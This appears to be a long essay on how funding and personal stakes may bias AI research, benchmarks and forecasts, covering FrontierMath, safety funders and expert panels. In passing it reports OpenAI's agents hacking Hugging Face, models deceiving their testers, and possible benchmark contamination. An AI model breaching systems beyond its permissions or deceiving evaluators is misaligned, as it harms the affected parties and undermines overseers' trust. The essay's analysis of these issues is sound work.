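Public money did not necessarily help. In one version, a public agency gave grants to every researcher who ran more than 75 trials a round, regardless of who had paid for them. A researcher who could afford only 60 trials would pass the threshold with 20 more from the sponsor and collect a public grant as well. A more cautious colleague with 70 trials would get nothing from the sponsor or the agency. This apparently fair policy made the field less accurate. When the agency ignored the trials that the sponsor had paid for, its grants made the field considerably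 more accurate.

A model like this can show that honest researchers are not enough to protect a field, but it can't show how often sponsors succeed. The researchers in the model never ask why their colleagues' methods give different answers. Real researchers eventually did, and some with company funding had leading roles in the 1989 trial. Heart researchers could correct themselves because everyone accepted patient deaths as the final measure. There is no comparable trial for testing whether an AI model is safe.

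The model also applies to sponsors that don't seek profit. A charity that funded only researchers whose methods tend to reveal danger would shift its field in the same way.

### Spreading true results selectively

A sponsor can also influence the researchers' audience without interfering with the research. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled a tactic that American tobacco companies used from the 1950s. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable studies, including independent ones, to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers.

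The model again has scientists testing two options, but this time they all use the same sound method. They publish all their results. The model adds policy-makers, who run no tests and hear from some of the scientists, and a propagandist, who reads every result and sends the policy-makers only real ones that favour the worse option. In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99 per cent sure of the right answer while the policy-makers became nearly certain of the wrong one.

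The propagandist relies on small studies that give the wrong result by chance. If the better treatment works 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of studies with ten patients will find that it worked for fewer than half of them. With 100 patients, the figure is 13 per cent, and with 1,000 it is less than a tenth of 1 per cent. Small studies therefore give the propagandist something to send to policy-makers almost every week. Hiring more scientists can backfire, because it gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from, while policy-makers still have time to listen to only a few scientists.

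Weatherall and colleagues also let the propagandist run studies and publish only the convenient ones. The propagandist then did best by splitting the budget into the smallest possible studies. With enough money for 1,000 patients, a single large study would almost certainly support the better treatment, but 1,000 single-patient studies would include about 450 in which that treatment failed, and the propagandist could publicise only those.

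The policy-makers are less rational than Weatherall and colleagues describe them. They treat what the propagandist sends as ordinary evidence, although a fully rational reader would ask how the propagandist chose it, and they sometimes count the same study twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but could still mislead. The policy-makers' failure to ask about selection is realistic, though, because many of Enke's participants also ignored missing evidence.

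Journalists can accidentally produce a milder version of this effect. In another simulation, policy-makers accepted the truth more slowly when a journalist reported one result for each side in every round.

Studies of AI models often use small samples and unsettled methods, so propagandists of any persuasion can find many results that support their view. They wouldn't have to fund, falsify or suppress anything. A lobbyist could forward every genuine experiment in which safety training worked, and a campaigner could do the same with experiments in which a model deceived its testers.

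### Industry money in AI research

Companies have a large presence in AI research. Bosten and Kleinberg examined author employment in 58,687 papers on language processing published between 2000 and 2024. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65 per cent of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. Over the whole period, the share was 35 per cent at EMNLP, a leading conference, and 18 per cent at workshops. Fewer than 3 per cent of all the papers came entirely from company staff, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with academics. Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company author as a conflict of interest, but they did not examine whether the findings differed from those of other papers.

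Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences to trace funding rather than employers. Companies helped fund about 10 per cent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for unfunded papers.

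Some of Gnewuch and Ruas's other results are weaker than they sound. They report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent of other funded papers. They apparently divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each.) That ratio falls as a group grows, even if the quality of its papers stays the same, and the group of other funded papers was five times as large. They also call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded research 2 per cent more than average, but publicly funded and unfunded papers are even more insular by the same measure.

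The medians are more useful. They suggest that company-funded work has more influence per paper, as one part of Holman and Bruner's model requires. The work may deserve that influence, since companies have given researchers widely used tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch, and may simply fund people who were already good. In the other part of the model, sponsors choose researchers whose methods suit them, and citation counts can't show whether this happens.

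Undisclosed ties are also evidence that people from industry are among the experts in AI policy debates. Casper and colleagues examined an article by 17 experts who wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several start-ups, had positions at for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. The experts later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which. Readers were entitled to know, but the omission doesn't make the article's argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues answer that argument separately on its merits.

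There is much less evidence of distorted findings, and some of the most specific concerns social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the statistical standards in different studies by Meta. When Meta's researchers measured whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted any result that chance would produce less than 10 per cent of the time. When Meta and outside collaborators studied possible harms to the 2020 American election, they used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One result was a 2.6 per cent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. Its p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so it did not count as significant, though it would have met the standard used for well-being. The stricter standard is good practice, and different teams may have chosen differently for innocent reasons, but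 readers can check the inconsistency, and it favours the company.

Medical researchers have compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. A similar study in AI would take one question, such as how often a certain safety technique fails, and compare the answers of company-funded and independent teams. Neither Bosten and Kleinberg nor Gnewuch and Ruas attempted this.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

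Outsiders can come close to measuring a sponsor's advantage in the case of FrontierMath, a benchmark that compares AI models on a standard set of mathematical problems that can take specialists hours or days. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. Soon afterwards, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25 per cent, when earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that the public learned OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only on the day OpenAI announced the o3 score.

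OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had access to all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. Many of them didn't know. A contractor complained about this in a post on the online forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In the discussion of the post, Epoch apologised and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

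If a company had broken this agreement, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it held than on the rest. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several later models, including GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the tier with the hardest problems) and GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

| Model | Problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when it did not |
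|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the models did worse on the problems that OpenAI had seen, which is the opposite of what cheating would produce. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems OpenAI had seen, but Epoch held back only 53 solutions from those tiers, so chance could easily account for the difference. That sample is also too small to rule out a real advantage of 20 points. The held-back Tier 4 problems may be easier than the ones OpenAI had seen, which would hide an advantage. Testing a rival company's model on both sets would show whether they are equally hard.

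These results concern later models, so they don't confirm the original 25 per cent. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's test of o3, and its own scores differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives possible innocent explanations for the difference, such as more computing power or a different selection of problems. The same page discloses that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model. Epoch kept the right to publish whatever it found, and reported that Grok 4 had solved 2 per cent of Tier 4, a poor result for the company that paid for the test.

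The benchmark's best-documented fault, errors in its problems, has no obvious connection with its sponsor. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected or removed 42 per cent of the problems in June 2026 because of errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September the company's newest model had scored 98 per cent on Tier 4. If that score covers all 41 unpublished problems, the model missed about one, so it must have solved nearly all of those that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch has since moved on to unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 that had no known solutions as of August 2026, so no sponsor could have had the answers in advance.

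### The few funders of AI safety

Safety research has its own sponsors, and one is much larger than the rest. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). (Transformer's lower figure presumably covers a narrower category.) Longview Philanthropy expected to increase its giving from $60 million to $350 million, and Macroscopic from $30 million to $100 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and expected to give $250 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving's share of the four funders' total would fall from 82 per cent to 59 per cent. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice.

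A list of funders can make a field look more diverse than it is. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about global health. Coefficient Giving has given the charity evaluator GiveWell about $1 billion to distribute, so GiveWell is hardly a counterweight to it. AI safety funders also pass money through one another. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's growing fame had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

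The next large donors will probably come from AI companies. Anthropic's founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at its IPO price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is more than a hundred times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, though much of it may go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nonprofits that examine AI companies may increasingly depend on large donors' fortunes. Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies' IPOs.

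Critics sometimes treat ties like these as proof of distortion. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, alleged on social media that Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient Giving's money, holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock, and concluded that METR could not assess Anthropic independently. Even if the figure is right, it shows only that the foundation has a financial stake in Anthropic. Bass also argues that the whole network profits from exaggerating the danger of AI and from protecting Anthropic. Both an alarming METR report and a reassuring one would fit that theory, so no report could count against it. A fairer test would compare METR's findings about Anthropic's models with its findings about other companies' models, or with what other testers found.

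Holman and Bruner modelled a subtler risk, that funding can shift a field's views even if no researcher changes their mind or slants a result. Coefficient Giving's priorities rest partly on the beliefs that powerful AI will come soon and that it will be dangerous, both of which Carlsmith's old team investigated. A funder that accepts those beliefs will understandably support researchers who share them, and those researchers will then train others. The ties between funders and companies show that this could happen, but they are not evidence that it has made the field's conclusions less accurate.

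New donors might not correct the slant, if it exists. People at Anthropic who want to fund AI safety will probably look for applicants with good publications and respected colleagues, as the public agency in the model did. To avoid rewarding Coefficient Giving's choices a second time, they would have to disregard the work it paid for, which is most of what some of the best-known applicants in the field have done.

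## Do people with a stake forecast AI differently, and less accurately?

If having a stake in AI distorts what specialists believe, or affects who becomes a specialist, their forecasts should differ from other people's and err in a consistent direction. A growing number of short-term AI forecasts can now be checked. Specialists mostly expected somewhat faster progress than people with no particular interest in AI did. They were more accurate on most of these questions because AI advanced faster than nearly everyone expected.

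### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded other participants. Forecasting closed a month before the release of ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the superforecasters with domain experts (people who work on the question's subject). Three of the AI questions were about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). Another was about when AI would win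 a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, but the domain experts gave them higher probabilities. Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of AI. All four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A combined ratio of between 2 and 4 is probably more accurate than the product of the ratios, about 65, which would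 be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent.

The domain experts were also more hopeful than the superforecasters on the tournament's questions about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The domain experts forecast that machines would capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 320,000. The machines captured about 10,000.

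In both AI and climate technology, specialists expected faster progress than generalists did. Selection, motivated reasoning or better knowledge could each explain this. The specialists' more optimistic forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' for AI but less accurate for climate technology, so a rule of always deferring to optimistic specialists, or always discounting them, would have helped in one field and hurt in the other. Two fields are too few to show how often optimistic specialists are right.

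The two groups also erred in the same direction. On hydrogen, their forecasts were $1 apart and both were at least $3 too low. On AI, the domain experts' average was 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters' was 9.7 per cent, while the correct figure in hindsight was 100 per cent. Even if having a stake explains the whole difference between the groups, that difference is much smaller than the error they shared.

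Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. That gap could easily be due to chance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes it as parity. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

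The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change, or one of assuming that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the fact that a stake in AI can't bias them is not enough reason to prefer them. On the AI tests, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

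One aim of the tournament was to find out whose long-term warnings deserve trust, by checking whether accurate short-term forecasters held distinctive views about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and worry about the coming century. So even if the domain experts had clearly done better at forecasting AI test scores, that would have been little evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

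### Other forecasts that have come due

An earlier experiment had similar results for forecasts of AI test scores. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected the forecasts between 2021 and 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made the best-calibrated forecasts. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved but the superforecasters were still guessing too low, so having no stake in AI evidently did not protect them from a persistent error.

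Forecasts by people who expect human-level AI soon have held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of mostly junior AI professionals, many of whom expected human-level AI within a few years. Their median forecasts for the 2025 test scores were largely accurate. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on the FrontierMath benchmark than those who expected it later.

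The best-known forecast of very fast progress is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, published with several colleagues in 2025. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted speed. At that rate, something expected to take ten months takes between 11 and 14. The error is not large, but it is in the direction that suits people known for warning that AI is close. The group also scored its own forecast, and had to decide how to score the vaguer parts of the scenario.

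### The expert panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, and the panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Part of participants' pay depends on accuracy, which gives them some reason to forecast what they believe rather than what suits them.

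The industry group does not stand out, although it should if a company salary made people expect faster progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, reports 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups on questions where one answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the differences may be real. But the same people answered all the questions, so one unusual group member could affect many comparisons at once.

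Individual experts nevertheless disagreed widely, and occupation explains very little of the disagreement. On one question about 2040, a quarter gave a probability above 81 per cent and another quarter gave one below 30 per cent.

There are three reasons not to conclude from this that stakes are harmless. First, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 gave a probability 30 percentage points higher than the other 56 did, the industry group's average would rise by only about 8 points, which could easily go unnoticed.

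The people who took part may also be unusual. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on Murphy and colleagues' recruitment list, 57 (3.5 per cent) took part, compared with 8.5 per cent of computer scientists. The researchers adjusted the results to make the participants' recorded characteristics match those of the groups they were meant to represent, and this changed the main findings little. But the adjustment can't correct for differences they didn't record. For example, employees with a lot of shares may have been less willing to answer.

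All four groups have a stake in AI being important. The panel's economists study the economics of AI, and its policy staff have jobs that depend on there being something to regulate. Superforecasters make a better comparison because they can forecast other subjects, such as elections or wars. They were statistically indistinguishable from the experts in 69 per cent of forecasts, expected less progress in 26 per cent, and expected more in only 4 per cent. The gap is small, and either the experts' stake in AI or their expertise could explain its direction.

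### Company leaders and the panel

The people with the largest stakes gave very different forecasts from the panel's. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence before the end of Donald Trump's second term, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in five to ten years. Elon Musk told a user of his social network that the user's estimate that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 was "about right". The median expert on the panel expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow by 2 per cent by 2030.

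The panel also considered three scenarios for 2030, the fastest of which has AI writing prize-worthy novels and outcompeting any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance. But the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose it in 2030 as the best description of the world. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected. That share can differ widely from the probability of the scenario itself, since someone who is almost certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid.

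The leaders' forecasts could be advertising, or sincere beliefs of the kind that lead people to found AI companies. They could also be based on unpublished results. Comparing their forecasts with their employees' would help distinguish these explanations, since employees see many of the same results but seldom have to raise money from investors. However, *Introducing LEAP* does not give separate forecasts for the 20 panel members at leading companies.

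Musk's prediction is the easiest to check. In December 2024 he wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not. In April 2026, the best AI systems could complete software tasks with 80 per cent reliability only if the tasks would take a human expert no more than about an hour and a half. On mathematics, however, the leaders were closer to the truth than the panel.

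### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, only one of which had been solved when LEAP surveyed its expert panel in August and September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 60 per cent chance by 2040.

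On 8 September 2026, a week before the first anniversary of that survey's close, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

The panel's 60 per cent forecast looks reasonable, since the event happened well before 2040, but the panel misjudged the timing. One in ten of a well-calibrated forecaster's 10 per cent forecasts will come true, so a single surprise proves little, though this one fits the pattern of the 2022 tournament. The result doesn't show whether people with a stake forecast worse, because academics, industry staff, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers.

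In their written reasons, many of the experts who gave high probabilities cited a statement by Hassabis in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One of them quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems. Hassabis had an obvious interest in the answer, but his forecast was off by only about two months, though he had the wrong company. The president, who had no such interest, was proved wrong within 15 months.

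Other sceptics on the panel were wrong about the mathematics but may be right on a technicality. They pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize. If the panel's question depends on the award, the answer for 2027 will still be no, and forecasters will score well for knowing the prize rules.

### What the panel has forecast since

The panel continued to underestimate AI over the next few months. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 per cent by the time the results came out, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A commenter pointed out that the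 set contained only 15 problems, so the new record amounted to five correct solutions. A score based on so few problems is an unreliable measure of ability, but the experts presumably knew what they were forecasting.

In April and May 2026, panel members forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

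The same survey repeated a 2025 question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. The question uses a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers from people who took part both times.

| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
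|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. On some questions, superforecasters now expect AI to advance sooner than the experts do. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, and the median expert expects this in 2030. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. It was defined in the survey as AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at reasonable cost.

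As results arrived, superforecasters without the specialists' stake in AI came to share their high expectations for it. This is some evidence that the specialists had good reasons, since we would not expect the change if their expectations came only from their stake. The evidence would be stronger if superforecasters had reached their new opinions independently, but they read the same news as everyone else, and much of it quotes specialists.

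Superforecasters have a stake in one AI question: when it will replace them. In the panel's survey published in February 2026, they were the group that most expected AI to beat superforecasters soon. Self-interest would lead us to expect the opposite. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's summary, arguing that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the full report was more nuanced. The company may be right about the wording, but it also has a stake, since it would lose customers if the institute's summary were correct.

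*Introducing LEAP* promised to compare the accuracy of the expert groups as questions resolved, but the institute's accounts of the surveys from late 2025 to June 2026 contain no accuracy scores by group. The panel has shown that industry staff and academics make similar forecasts, but it has not yet shown whether they are equally accurate.

### Economists and people who work on AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI industry staff, AI policy staff, superforecasters and the public how likely AI progress was to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030, and what would happen to the American economy in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

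The industry sample was very small. Karger and colleagues invited roughly 2,200 people at AI companies, of whom 30 completed the survey and 27 met the criteria for inclusion. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which is less than some AI engineers earn. In most of the results, they combined these 27 with 25 policy staff as "AI experts". This puts someone at a think tank who wants to restrict AI companies in the same group as those companies' engineers. If their stakes biased their forecasts in opposite directions, the group average would hide it.

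The groups hardly differed on how fast AI would advance. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, AI experts 16 per cent, superforecasters 13 per cent and the public 18 per cent. All the groups also expected the economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2020s, close to the recent rate.

The groups disagreed more about the eventual effects of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those from LEAP, whose members answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual economic growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress by 2030.

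| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Public | 4.5% | 5.0% |

In both surveys, people who work on AI expected more growth than economists did. Karger and colleagues' median of 5.3 per cent comes from only 47 AI experts, so the true median for such people could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 7 per cent. But LEAP had 126 AI experts and found the same pattern.

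LEAP's computer scientists, more than half of whom are professors, gave nearly the same answer as the industry and policy staff, so a financial stake in AI companies is not the obvious explanation. The disagreement seems to be between economists and people who know the technology, whoever employs them. The economists wrote that businesses had taken decades to make good use of electricity and computers, and that ageing populations and energy shortages would hold growth back. Each group gives more weight to the subject it knows best. Perhaps the economists understand these delays better than engineers do, or perhaps they know too little about what such machines could do, and the answer will not be known until the late 2040s.

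Both projects received money from Coefficient Giving. The results don't obviously support the funder's belief that powerful AI is coming soon, since most participants expected slower progress than the company leaders did, and only modest economic growth.

### Opinions about danger

Stakes may matter more for opinions about danger, which can't be checked against test scores. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The experts' answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would try to preserve itself.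 This second group put more weight on safety research and wanted companies to build general AI later.

The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
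| General AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks overstated, as you would expect given their stake, but they were also slightly less confident that people could switch a bad system off. Both differences are too small to mean much in a sample of this size. The safety researchers were the obvious outliers, as you would expect given the kind of people who go into that job.

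Field's groups are too small for firm conclusions. About 18 participants worked in industry and 10 in safety, and not all of them answered every question. The averages for the safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. Among industry staff, 36 per cent wanted general AI as soon as possible, compared with 23 per cent of academics, but the same arithmetic suggests that the 36 per cent was five people.

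Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. Of all participants, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining such ideas is the place to start, which assumes that ignorance causes the lack of concern. But people might equally not read about the danger because they find it implausible. Similarly, the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, but this doesn't show that learning more about it would reduce their concern.

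A larger survey suggests that people outside the safety field see serious risks from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's forecasts of whether AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 per cent, the median expert at 62 and the median member of the public at 35. The experts put the chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow this decade and 10 per cent if it is rapid. A shareholder and a campaigner could each cite these figures to support their position.

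### Stakes that nobody has measured

All these researchers sorted people by occupation, which is a crude guide to what they stand to gain. An early Anthropic employee may own shares worth a fortune and an engineer at a failing start-up may hold worthless options, but both count as "industry". A professor may advise an AI company or have pension savings in Nvidia. No study of AI forecasts has recorded how much of each participant's wealth depends on AI, although a single question offering five or six ranges would be a start.

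No one has randomly assigned people a stake in AI, as Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two sides of a lawsuit. A small experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give half of their participants a ticket that pays $50 if AI reaches a certain score by the end of the year, and the other half a ticket that pays $50 if it doesn't. Everyone would then read the same evidence and earn more for an accurate forecast. A systematic difference between the two groups' forecasts would show that a stake can bias AI forecasts, but not how years of owning valuable shares would affect them.

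LEAP could get closer to real stakes because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Some of them will join AI companies, leave them or sell their shares. If their forecasts change when they acquire or sell a stake, and the forecasts of similar people whose stakes stay the same don't, selection can't explain the change. The difficulty is that the sample would be small. When forecasts are as widely spread as they were on the Millennium Prize question, even a simple comparison of 20 employees of leading companies with the rest of the panel would probably miss any gap smaller than about 20 percentage points.

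## Judging one's own employer: safety staff inside AI companies

AI company staff also have to judge whether their employer does more good than harm, and they can't settle that with a test score. This is most awkward for safety researchers, many of whom chose their work because they think AI could kill everyone.

### The careful-company argument

Many of them accept some version of an argument with four premises:

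1. Someone will soon build very powerful AI, whether or not this company does.
2. This company is more careful than its rivals.
3. A careful company at the front reduces the danger by more than its racing adds.
4. A safety researcher can do more good inside the company than outside it.

If all four are true, working at the company does good.

The belief that powerful AI is coming anyway is hard to test, because nobody can observe a world without OpenAI or Anthropic. It is also convenient, since people feel less responsible for something that would have happened without them. If the staff of four companies each believe that the other three will carry on, all four will carry on, and each can point to the others as proof. Campaigners for a ban have a stake in believing the opposite, because their work is pointless if nobody can stop AI.

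Staff know their own company's safety work in detail but learn about a rival's mostly from its papers and scandals, so they would probably think their own company more careful even without pride or loyalty. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, is less sure that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, and in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) attributes Anthropic's lack of an equally severe incident partly to luck.

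In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. That could be true even if Anthropic is the most careful company, because it could also be the most likely to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) first. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of being first, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence if it is. The chance that it causes a disaster is then 5 per cent. For a rival that is twice as likely to lose control but has only a 20 per cent chance of being first, the figure is 4 per cent.

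The belief that safety requires being at the front of AI development deserves particular suspicion because it implies that the safest strategy is also the most profitable. It also depends on what a company could do with its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes the company's plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

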